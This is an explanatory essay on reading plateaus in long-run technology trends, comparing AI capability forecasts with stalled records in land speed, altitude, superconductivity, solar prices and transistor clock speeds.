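# How to interpret plateaus in long-run AI progress trends

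## What a plateau is and the three ways to read one

A plateau is a period when a measure that had been improving steadily improves little or not at all. The records of many technologies contain one, and observers of artificial intelligence (AI) have reported several. Forecasting past a plateau requires deciding whether it is a lasting slowdown, a pause, or a measurement artifact. In a lasting slowdown, the old rate of progress does not return within the forecast period. In a pause, progress later resumes at the old rate or faster. In a measurement artifact, the technology keeps improving but the measure does not show it.

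Whether a plateau counts as a lasting slowdown or a pause depends on the period of the forecast. Ten flat years are a lasting slowdown for someone planning five years ahead, but may turn out to be a pause for someone planning thirty years ahead.

### Trends, levels and slopes

A long-run trend is the pattern left in a measure once one looks past the ups and downs of single years. In technology the pattern is often exponential: the measure grows by the same percentage each year, and not by the same amount. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) models long-term performance in this way, with the formula

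Q(t) = Q₀ · exp(k(t − t₀))

Here Q₀ is performance at the starting date t₀, and k is a growth rate that varies by technology. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives ln Q(t) = ln Q₀ + k(t − t₀), a straight line with slope k. Forecasters therefore like to plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 80 to 160. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or roughly 0.69/k.

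A straight line can break in two ways. A change of level shifts the line up or down and leaves it as steep as before. A change of slope makes it steeper or flatter from then on. The date of either is a breakpoint. Researchers who study the effects of a new hospital policy or a school closure need to tell the two apart, and they do it with segmented regression, which fits a separate line to each side of a known date. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the standard equation:

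Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + error

T is time counted from the breakpoint, and X is 0 before it and 1 after it. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ is the jump in level and β₃ is the change in slope. *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals* calls a change of level an "immediate" effect and a change of slope a "sustained" one. If Y is the logarithm of a technology's performance, an error in the level puts a forecast off by the same factor in every future year, while an error in the slope puts it off by a factor that grows every year.

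### One flat year, three forecasts

Suppose engineers test the best available version of a machine every January. In 2020 the best one handles 10 items a second, and that figure doubles every year to reach 160 in 2024. In January 2025 it is still 160. What should we expect it to be in January 2028?

| January | Lasting slowdown (no further growth) | Pause (old rate returns) | Measurement artifact (growth never stopped) |
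|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 2026 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| 2027 | 160 | 640 | 1,280 |
| 2028 | 160 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

The highest forecast for 2028 is sixteen times the lowest. A milder slowdown, in which the machine takes three years for each doubling, gives 320 in 2028, an eighth of the highest forecast.

A pause changes the level of the trend. The machine runs a year behind its old schedule, at half the speed it would otherwise have had, and that factor of two stays the same however far ahead one looks. (A pause can also end in a catch-up. If the doubling time fell to nine months after 2025, the machine would be back on its old line at 2,560 by 2028.) A lasting slowdown changes the slope, and its distance from the other forecasts doubles every year. Confusing a slowdown with a pause or an artifact is therefore the more serious mistake, because confusing a pause with an artifact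 puts the forecast off by only one doubling.

The artifact column gives the machine's speed, not the test reading. If the counter on the test rig cannot register more than 160 items a second, the reading will stay at 160 through 2028 while the machine reaches 2,560. Forecasts of the reading and of the machine's speed will then differ by as much as the slowdown and artifact columns do, and only a different test can reveal the gap.

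None of this helps much in January 2025, when all three readings fit the six data points equally well. According to *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, an analyst needs at least two measurements on each side of a breakpoint to estimate a change in slope, and the flat year has supplied only one. Formal tests for breaks also have too few data points here. It helps to measure a plateau in doubling times rather than years. In one flat year, this machine misses one doubling. A technology that doubles every seven months would have missed a factor of more than three in the same year, while one that doubles every five years would have missed about 15 percent, which ordinary noise could hide.

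### S-curves, alone and in succession

No physical quantity grows exponentially for ever, and the usual model of how growth ends is the S-curve. It is also the most widely used growth curve in the forecasting studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews. Its common form, the logistic curve, is

Y(t) = L / (1 + a·exp(−bt))

where L is the ceiling and a and b fix the position and steepness of the curve. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at the inflection point, which lies at half the ceiling, and the curve is symmetrical about it. The percentage growth rate behaves differently. It equals b(1 − Y/L), so it falls from the very beginning, imperceptibly at first, and is down to half its initial value at the inflection point.

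Early in the curve, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to (L/a)·exp(bt), a plain exponential. The ceiling L appears only in a ratio with a, so early data can pin down the ratio but not the ceiling. For the machine at 160 items a second, the growth rate would have dropped to 98.4 percent of its initial value if the ceiling were 10,000, and to 99.8 percent if it were 100,000. No real data set is clean enough to separate those. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) concludes that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it, because the growth phase carries little information about the slowing phase. A confident date for the top of an S-curve therefore deserves very little trust if it was estimated from the lower half.

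A logistic curve flattens gradually. One that begins by doubling every year takes more than six years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. A trend that doubles every year and then goes flat within a single year is therefore not following a single logistic curve, and its plateau needs another explanation, such as a hard limit, a faulty test, or a gap between one technology and its successor.

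That last possibility is common, because many long exponentials are composites. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, describe them as several overlapping S-curves, one for each technology. A technology improves slowly during development, then exponentially as it expands, and slows again at maturity when it reaches its technical limits. If each technology brings a tenfold gain and its successor enters the steep phase just as it slows, the combined record looks like one straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the successor is late, the record stays flat until it arrives. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, found such waves, separated by flat years, in a record usually treated as a single smooth exponential. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built the pattern into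 a forecasting model called Step And Wait, as an alternative to smooth laws.

A flat stretch is ordinary in a record like that, and it can be read as a pause as long as there is another S-curve to take over. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves that if capability is the product of several S-curves, it grows exponentially, at a declining rate in the later stages, until the last component passes its inflection point, and then it plateaus. The whole succession may also have a ceiling, since a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones, as *Forecasting* (2020) notes. Past successions are therefore some evidence for another, but no guarantee. It is usually better to ask whether a successor is already at work in laboratories than how well the old curve fits.

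### What goes in and what comes out

So far "progress" has meant a single line on a graph, but in AI it helps to separate at least two sets of lines, inputs and outputs. Inputs are the computing power (or "compute"), data, money and researchers' work that go into building AI systems. Outputs are what those systems can do, measured by test scores, error rates or the length of the tasks they complete.

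Most output measures come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, such as a few hundred science questions with known answers, so that people can compare systems built years apart. A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, even if the systems keep improving (researchers call this saturation). Benchmarks can also overstate ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on the test questions, which raises the score without raising the ability, and that rise could hide a real plateau.

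Developers build a modern AI model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it a huge amount of text and other material, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers, so each use takes extra compute.

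These methods can behave like separate S-curves. Gains from pretraining might shrink while gains from reinforcement learning keep overall performance rising, or keep it rising only on some tasks. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judge that improvements from reasoning training seem to carry over to other kinds of task less well than improvements from pretraining do. If so, scores could rise on a benchmark of checkable mathematics and level off on a benchmark of open-ended work in the same year.

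According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Outputs can stall even while these inputs grow. Scaling laws, the known regularities that link the two, are patterns in past data, and they predict technical error rather than usefulness. Hobbs and colleagues consider it possible that larger models will keep getting better at predicting their training data without getting better at anything people will pay for.

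The opposite can also happen, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same machines. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would still get the equivalent of 2.8 times as much each year. But a stall in compute might eventually slow this progress too, because some of the best ideas seem to help only in large models.

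Inputs are sometimes easier to forecast than outputs because some of their limits can be calculated. In 2025, the compute that developers devoted to reasoning training was growing about tenfold a year from a small base. It is part of total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, so it cannot outgrow the total indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that it would catch up with the total around 2026. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, even if nothing had gone wrong with the method.

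### What planners stand to lose

Hobbs and colleagues also show how much an AI forecast depends on how a plateau is read. They took one trend, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In data up to October 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. They extended the trend to 2030 under several rules. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. If progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. Over five years, these three rules multiply task length by 2, nearly 30 and about 380, and another rule, for acceleration, gives a higher figure. Hobbs and colleagues call the projections illustrative and assign them no probabilities. Task length has already exceeded their stall projection. Their table of observed task lengths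 lists 137 minutes for the leading system, at a 50 percent success rate, and the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives about 12 hours for February 2026.

The Government Office for Science sorts its AI scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated by 2030, and government departments use these scenarios to test policies. If progress has slowed, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and if it has continued, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. A retraining scheme or safety regime that suits one of these cases may be useless in the other.

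*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that it is safer for scientific institutions to assume that a plateau will pass. By its reasoning, institutions that prepare for continued progress lose nothing if progress stalls, because today's systems already call for the same reforms, while those that wait for a plateau will have to make larger changes in less time if progress continues. This argument works for reforms that are needed anyway. It is weaker for measures that make sense only if progress continues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that acting too early can entrench rules that do not work.

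Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, adds a danger specific to pauses. During a flat stretch, officials relax, and people who warned of rapid progress lose credibility. Meanwhile, chips keep getting cheaper and the supply of energy and trained people grows, so a new method can draw on far more resources than its predecessor could, and progress may be faster than before the pause. Leicht thinks most plateaus in AI would be temporary, which is more an assumption than a finding, and the build-up he describes requires inputs to keep growing while outputs are flat. His advice does not depend on the assumption. He recommends that governments spend less effort on predictions and more on regulators with the expertise and access to assess new systems' capabilities themselves.

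## Engineering records that stalled, and how long the stalls lasted

Older technologies can be used to check the assumption that most plateaus are temporary. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects eleven data series, most of them records of the highest, fastest or hottest thing achieved so far. AI Impacts is a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI. The series contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years (20 on average), and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years (21 on average). AI Impacts looked for visible changes in the data and did no statistical analysis.

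| Series | Years of data | Plateaus (starting year and length) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30 years) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
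| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of optical fibre | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

The count of 18 includes the two accelerator entries, even though the record energy only slowed and never stopped rising. Plateaus took up about 45 percent of these technologies' combined years.

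### Four of the records

Until 1963, every holder of the land speed record was a car whose engine drove its wheels. Progress had slowed to 1.8 miles per hour (mph) a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, and a record that John Cobb set in 1947 still stood. Then drivers began to use turbojets. Lobner's *Farewell, Craig Breedlove! Thanks for the Inspiration and the Memories* describes a duel from 1963 to 1965, mainly between Craig Breedlove and Art Arfons, in which Breedlove became the first to pass 400, 500 and 600 mph. At its fastest, the record rose by 164 mph a year. Anyone who followed only the official car record would have missed the end of the plateau at first, because Breedlove's run of 407 mph in September 1963 broke the rules. His car had three wheels and the engine drove none of them, and the governing bodies did not settle the matter until December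 1964.

The record for the tallest structure is a stranger case. In 1963 it went to a television mast of 628.8 metres, a thin tower that steel cables hold upright, and it hardly moved until the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, reached 829.8 metres in 2009. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* (2018) also has a separate series for buildings, which rose from 381 metres in 1931 to 509 in 2004, before the Burj Khalifa. According to Barr (2017), the tallest buildings of the 1950s were typically above 175 metres, and by the 1990s buildings above 300 metres were common. Skyscrapers therefore grew a good deal during a 46-year plateau in the overall record, and the record did not show it because a mast was still taller. (Computer chips are a better-known example of the same thing, since their clock speeds stopped rising while their transistor counts did not.)

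Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, which physicists would like to raise. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a slow climb in the record from about 4 kelvin (K) in 1911 to just under 30 K in 1986. The leading theory seemed to put the ceiling at about 30 K, so a forecaster in 1985 had good reason to think the record was near the top of its S-curve. In 1986 physicists found a new class of ceramics that exceeded the supposed limit, and by 1987 one of them had reached 93 K.

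AI Impacts counts a 27-year plateau in the superconducting temperature record from 1988, although the record rose to 133 K in 1993. The plateau ended only because physicists began to squeeze hydrogen compounds to extreme pressures. Including those results, the record had reached 296 K by 2025, at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. At ordinary pressure, 133 K remained the record for 33 years, until a team at the University of Houston reported 151 K in March 2026, according to Schafler's *University of Houston Physicists Break Superconductivity Temperature Record*. (Science News' *When the pressure’s off, this superconductor appears to break records* treated the result as unconfirmed.) A gain of 18 K in 33 years is 0.55 K a year, slightly more than the 0.41 K a year that AI Impacts gives for the period before the ceramics.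 This is a lasting slowdown compared with the rapid gains of the late 1980s, but it is close to the century's normal pace.

No one set a new altitude record between 1935 and 1951, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) suggests that the Second World War had diverted research to other areas. Rocket aircraft then raised the record from 24 to 51 kilometres in ten years. Yuri Gagarin reached 327 kilometres in 1961, and the crew of Apollo 13 went 400,171 kilometres from Earth in 1970. That record stood for 56 years, until NASA (2026) announced in April 2026 that the Artemis II astronauts had passed it, on a flight that would take them about 406,771 kilometres from Earth. The gain is under 2 percent, whereas the record grew more than a thousandfold between 1961 and 1970. The plateau has ended in the sense that there is a new record, but the old rate of growth has not returned,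 so the slowdown was a lasting one for almost anyone who made a forecast after 1970.

### Plateaus that had not ended

Fourteen of the 18 plateaus ended within their series, after 19.5 years on average. Four were still running when the data stopped: tractors after 30 years, locomotives and steam plants after 10 each, and altitude after 53. Counting the locomotive plateau as still running is a judgement call, since it runs almost to the end of its data. The tractor, locomotive and steam plant series stop when they do only because AI Impacts took them from *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, a 1981 book by the economist Devendra Sahal.

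The average of 21 years treats the four unfinished plateaus as if they had ended when the data did, so it is too low. Leaving them out makes matters worse, because the longest plateaus are the likeliest to be unfinished. A standard remedy is to assume that every plateau has the same chance of ending in any given year, and to estimate that chance by dividing the number of endings by the total number of flat years:

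14 / 376 = 3.7 percent a year

The average stall length is the inverse of this, about 27 years. Artemis II ended a fifteenth stall, which lowers the average to 25 years. AI Impacts' land speed series stops in 1997, when a jet car called ThrustSSC set a record of 763 mph that still stood in 2026. Adding those 29 years brings the average back to 27.

The assumption that a plateau has a constant chance of ending is doubtful. Four plateaus ended after five years and the next to end lasted twelve, so in this small sample a plateau that continued past its fifth year usually lasted another decade. The 18 cases are also not independent, because seven of them overlapped with the Second World War.

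### Why progress stopped, and what restarted it

AI Impacts lists several possible causes without testing them. One is a physical limit, such as the Carnot efficiency, which is the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work at given temperatures. Another comes from Sahal, who argued that technologies develop along "technological guideposts", basic designs whose essentials stay the same while engineers make many small improvements. In his account, progress stops when engineers have built the best possible version of a design, and restarts when someone introduces a new one. Sood and colleagues add that Sahal attributed this kind of maturity to limits of scale or complexity, where a machine becomes too large, or has too many parts, to improve further.

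The other causes lie outside the machine. The system in which people use a technology may limit its size. Prices may change. When fuel is cheap, for example, there is little reason to build a more efficient tractor. Research may move to other problems, as it did during the war, and governments may regulate the technology. The forecast depends on the cause. Progress beyond an exhausted design requires a new one, while a plateau due to cheap fuel may end without any invention as soon as fuel becomes expensive.

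The airspeed record has stalled several times. Aircraft with piston engines and propellers took it to 755 kilometres per hour (km/h) in April 1939. Jets raised it to 976 km/h in November 1945 and 1,822 km/h in 1956. The official record stayed flat throughout the war, but this was a measurement artifact, because German pilots of rocket aircraft secretly reached 1,004 km/h in 1941 and 1,130 km/h in 1944. Two US Air Force officers set the last record in July 1976, flying a Lockheed SR-71 at 2,193 mph (about 3,530 km/h). The pilot, Eldon Joersz, later told Woolen (*SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*) that the crew had never given much thought to how long the record would last.

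Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay about forecasts of S-curves, describes the history of the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, followed by too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster. Faster technology existed throughout the plateau, which supports that explanation. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards the record, which is for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. A successor technology in the laboratory is a good sign that a plateau will end, but someone must also be willing to pay to develop it.

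### The solar price stall

In 1980 a solar panel cost $30 per watt of capacity, in 2008 dollars. The price fell steadily until 2003, when it began to rise, according to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008). Most panels contain highly purified silicon, which was in short supply and accounted for as much as a third of a panel's cost. The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) traced the shortage to Germany, which greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004, so that demand for panels grew faster than silicon producers could expand. A kilogram of silicon cost about $25 in 2003. By 2007 it cost $400 on the spot market, according to MIT Technology Review, and The Economist gave prices of up to $250 for 2008.

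Average US prices for modules (the finished panels) appear in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2005-2015*, without adjustment for inflation:

| Year | Dollars per watt | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.19 | – |
| 2006 | 3.50 | +10% |
| 2007 | 3.37 | −4% |
| 2008 | 3.49 | +4% |
| 2009 | 2.79 | −20% |
| 2010 | 1.96 | −30% |
| 2011 | 1.59 | −19% |
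| 2012 | 1.15 | −28% |
| 2013 | 0.75 | −35% |
| 2014 | 0.87 | +16% |
| 2015 | 0.71 | −18% |

In the summer of 2008, just before prices collapsed, both magazines predicted relief. MIT Technology Review pointed to an expected jump in silicon production and wrote that most observers agreed. The magazines could identify the cause of the plateau and see it going away. Evidence for a pause gets about as good as that, yet it wasn't enough to predict how far prices would fall. Prices had declined by an average of about 7 percent a year between 1980 and 2008. Extending that rate from the 2008 price would have produced a forecast of about $2.40 for 2013, more than three times the actual figure.

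The rebound was no better a guide to the long-run trend than the stall, because prices respond to shortages and gluts as well as to technology. For three decades, solar module prices had followed an 80 percent learning curve, falling by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number ever produced. *Are Recent Declines in Solar PV Module Prices Sustainable* found prices above this curve in 2008 and 2009, which most observers blamed on the silicon shortage, so progress looked slower than it was. Prices then fell faster than the curve predicted. According to *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, industry analysts thought this might be largely because manufacturers had built too many factories. If so, the rebound made progress look faster than it was, and a forecast based only on recent prices would be misleading.

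### Forecasts of levelling off that came too early

People have also made the opposite mistake with solar power, predicting a plateau too early. In the early 1980s most observers expected the cost of silicon cells to fall towards a floor and stay there. Some experts put that floor at about $1 per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *Price Trends Since The Early Solar Years*. By 2013 modules sold for less than that, even before adjusting for thirty years of inflation.

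Forecasts of global solar installations were repeatedly too low. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. The projections repeatedly showed annual installations levelling off at about their current rate, but installations kept growing. The agency presents such projections as scenarios under given policies, not as predictions. That is a partial defence, but it does not explain why the projections kept erring in the same direction.

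United Nations projections of birth rates show the same pattern in a falling trend. Where birth rates were declining, forecasters repeatedly expected the decline to slow soon, but it continued at the old pace. Astral Codex Ten concedes that South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling. The forecasters were right that birth rates cannot fall for ever, but they had no good way to tell when the decline would slow.

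Astral Codex Ten chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so the examples show that forecasts of levelling off can be wrong many times in a row, but not how often such forecasts are wrong. The essay recommends working out what drives the trend and, where nobody knows, using the rule of thumb that a trend lasts about as long again as it has already lasted.

### How well these cases fit AI

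A forecaster who uses the AI Impacts plateaus as a reference class for AI assumes they are similar enough to an AI plateau to supply a starting estimate of how long it will last. There are reasons to doubt this. Eight of the eleven series come from AI Impacts' investigation of sudden jumps in technology, which was likely to turn up records that stall and then leap. Grace (2020), summarising that investigation, wrote that much of the data seemed "at least somewhat unreliable" and that the methods involved many judgements, but expected the broad outlines to be correct. The collection also contains no plateau shorter than five years, probably because a shorter one is hard to see on a graph that covers a century. Worries about AI usually begin after a flat year or two, and the collection can't be used to estimate how many flat stretches of that length end soon afterwards.

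Sood and colleagues studied a more systematic sample of 25 technologies in six markets, covering 804 technology-years. Their Step And Wait model predicted performance better than smooth curves did. Sood and Tellis also describe gas-discharge lighting, which stagnated for almost 20 years, lost its lead to a rival technology and then improved enough to regain it. Two findings from the larger sample have opposite implications for AI. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones, but in markets with more competitors, improvements were smaller and came after longer waits.

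Many of the AI Impacts records also depended on a few people who wanted to break them. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* concludes that building height did not track the underlying technology at all. AI companies compete for customers, which gives them more reason to push past an obstacle, and they compete on many measures at once, so a plateau in one matters less. The closest matches to AI in the collection may be the series with commercial users, namely tractors, locomotives, power plants and optical fibre. Their three finished plateaus each lasted five years, about as long as the solar stall. But their three unfinished ones had already lasted 10, 10 and 30 years, so commercial demand does not guarantee a quick recovery.

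The largest difficulty is the difference in time scale. Twenty-one years is a very long time in AI, where the length of tasks that systems can complete doubled about every seven months up to late 2025. The plateaus look quite different when measured in missed doublings rather than years.

| Record | Growth before the plateau | Doubling time | Flat years | Doublings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure height | 381 m (1931) to 628.8 m (1963) | 44 years | 46 | 1 |
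| Altitude, first plateau | 11 km (1923) to 22 km (1935) | 12 years | 16 | 1.3 |
| Airspeed | 755 km/h (1939) to 3,530 km/h (1976) | 17 years | 50, unfinished | 3 |
| Altitude, second plateau | 327 km (1961) to 400,171 km (1970) | 11 months | 56 | 64 |

By this count, the 46 years in which the tallest structure hardly grew correspond to about seven months of AI progress, and the half-century without a new airspeed record to less than two years. If AI plateaus resemble the first three rows, they should be short. The last row is the exception, and the only one in which the record had been growing about as fast as AI does now. Two governments funded the space race that drove this growth, and once they stopped paying for longer journeys, the earlier rapid progress did not bring the next record any sooner. AI has grown quickly on rapidly rising investment, so a plateau caused by a loss of investment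 could last much longer than one caused by a single method reaching its limits.

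## Transistor scaling, where clock speeds stopped and transistor counts did not

A computer chip works by turning transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on and off. For about 25 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and its clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second, doubled about every two and a half. In 2004 clock speeds almost stopped rising, but transistor counts kept rising. Engineers understood the cause at the time, so the case is a good test of how much a physical explanation helps a forecaster.

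### Moore's observation and his revision of it

Moore's law began as an observation in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), written when Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore explained that adding components to a chip at first makes each one cheaper, but beyond some point so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, bringing the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points.

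Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. That left a factor of about 100, which he credited to clever design, mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down. But little wasted space remained, and he doubted that clever design could contribute more than another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

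The arithmetic supports him. The two remaining factors had multiplied to 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. His new rate then lasted far longer than he could reasonably have expected. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) compares the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor with the 54 billion of Nvidia's A100. Those chips date from 1971 and 2020, so the count doubled every two years for 49 years.

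Moore predicted this change of slope while his data still fitted the old one. He knew what the trend consisted of and which part was running out, so he could predict a change that he could not have found by curve-fitting.

### Dennard scaling, step by step

Smaller transistors were also faster, and for a long time they did not make chips hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through their reasoning. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation, and lower the voltages by the same factor.

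- Each transistor occupies 1/κ² of its old area, so about twice as many fit in the same space.
- Each one switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuit has to move. C falls by κ and V² by κ², so the energy falls by κ³, or about 2.7.

Power per unit area is the number of transistors in that area, times the energy per switch, times the number of switches per second:

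κ² × 1/κ³ × κ = 1

Each generation could therefore do about 2.7 times as much work for the same power and at about the same cost.

Chipmakers raised clock speeds faster than this. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) found that clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation instead of rising 1.4 times. Designers achieved this by dividing the work into ever shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays in the late 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. The extra speed required a lot of power. Excluding improvements in manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 but consumed 23 times as much power, according to the National Research Council. Clock speed, like Moore's component count, was a composite trend, and one of its parts, the shortening of steps, was nearly exhausted by 2004 whatever happened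 to the voltage.

### The floor under the voltage

A transistor is off when an energy barrier stops electrons from flowing through it. But electrons at any given temperature have a range of energies, and the few that always get over the barrier form a leakage current. The height of the barrier is the threshold voltage, and leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower it by 100 millivolts.

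Dennard's recipe requires the threshold voltage to fall along with everything else, but shrinking a transistor doesn't narrow the electrons' range of energies, which depends on temperature. A lower threshold therefore lets more current leak. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was small enough for designers to ignore. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply leakage by 100,000. By the 90-nanometre (nm) process, which Intel introduced in 2004, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use. (Process names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip. A lower number still means a newer process.)

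With the threshold stuck, the supply voltage could not fall much either, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. If the voltage stays put, the energy per switch falls only by κ, and the formula becomes

κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ² ≈ 2

So power per unit area would double with every generation. Air cooling could handle about 130 watts per chip, and processors were already close to that limit.

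Intel stopped pushing for higher clock speeds in 2004. It scrapped Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and moved its engineers to chips with two processors. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to difficulties with the 90 nm process and with power consumption. In October Intel also cancelled a Pentium 4 that was to run at 4 gigahertz (GHz), or four billion clock cycles a second. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, noted that this ended a 25-year run of rising clock speeds, from 5 megahertz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz. The Register (2004) wrote that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006.

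Intel first sold a desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz in 2014. In 2024 it sold one that could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, but the old trend would have put it at about 650 GHz. Shape of Code's *Median system cpu clock frequency over last 15 years* (2024) points out that graphs of clock speed usually follow the fastest product on the market, and puts the end of the rise at around 2010. Whether the rise ended in 2004 or 2010, the slowdown has lasted, and clock speeds have fallen about seven doublings behind the old trend since 2004.

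### What happened to the other measures

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. This only helps if the software can divide its work between the cores. For software that cannot, the usual measure of a chip is single-thread performance, the speed at which it runs one sequence of instructions.

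| Measure | Up to about 2004 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubled every 2.6 years | Rose about 60% in 20 years |
| Single-thread performance | Grew more than 50% a year | Grew 23% a year to 2011, 12% to 2015, then about 3.5% |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled every 2 years | Doubled every 2 years |

The early figure for single-thread performance comes from the National Research Council, and the later ones come from the 2017 edition of *Computer Architecture*, a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, a 2018 update of a widely used graph, showed that transistor counts were still growing exponentially. He attributed most of the remaining single-thread gains to compilers, the programs that translate code for the chip, which had become able to make parts of that code run in parallel.

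Part of the growth in the last row of the table came from making chips bigger. Intel's 1971 processor measured about 12 square millimetres and the A100 measures 826, which accounts for about six of the 24 doublings between them. Density, the number of transistors per unit of area, doubled only every 2.7 years. Chips cannot get much bigger than the A100, because the machines that print them can expose only a limited area at a time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia responded by joining two pieces of silicon and selling them as one processor from 2024. The pair has 208 billion transistors, which is right on the two-year schedule. Each piece has 104 billion, less than twice as many as the A100 had four years earlier. The latest doubling therefore came from adding a second chip, which matters when extrapolating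 transistor counts.

### Intel's late process and the memory cell that stopped shrinking

Transistor density also stalled at times. Intel brought its 14 nm process to market in 2014 and planned to follow it with a 10 nm process about two years later, but after repeated delays, 10 nm chips did not arrive in volume until 2019. By Intel's count, density then rose from 37.5 million to 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre. This was a bigger step than usual, but still only one doubling every three and a half years. Intel's next doubling took another four years, until late 2023, so the company did not return to its old pace.

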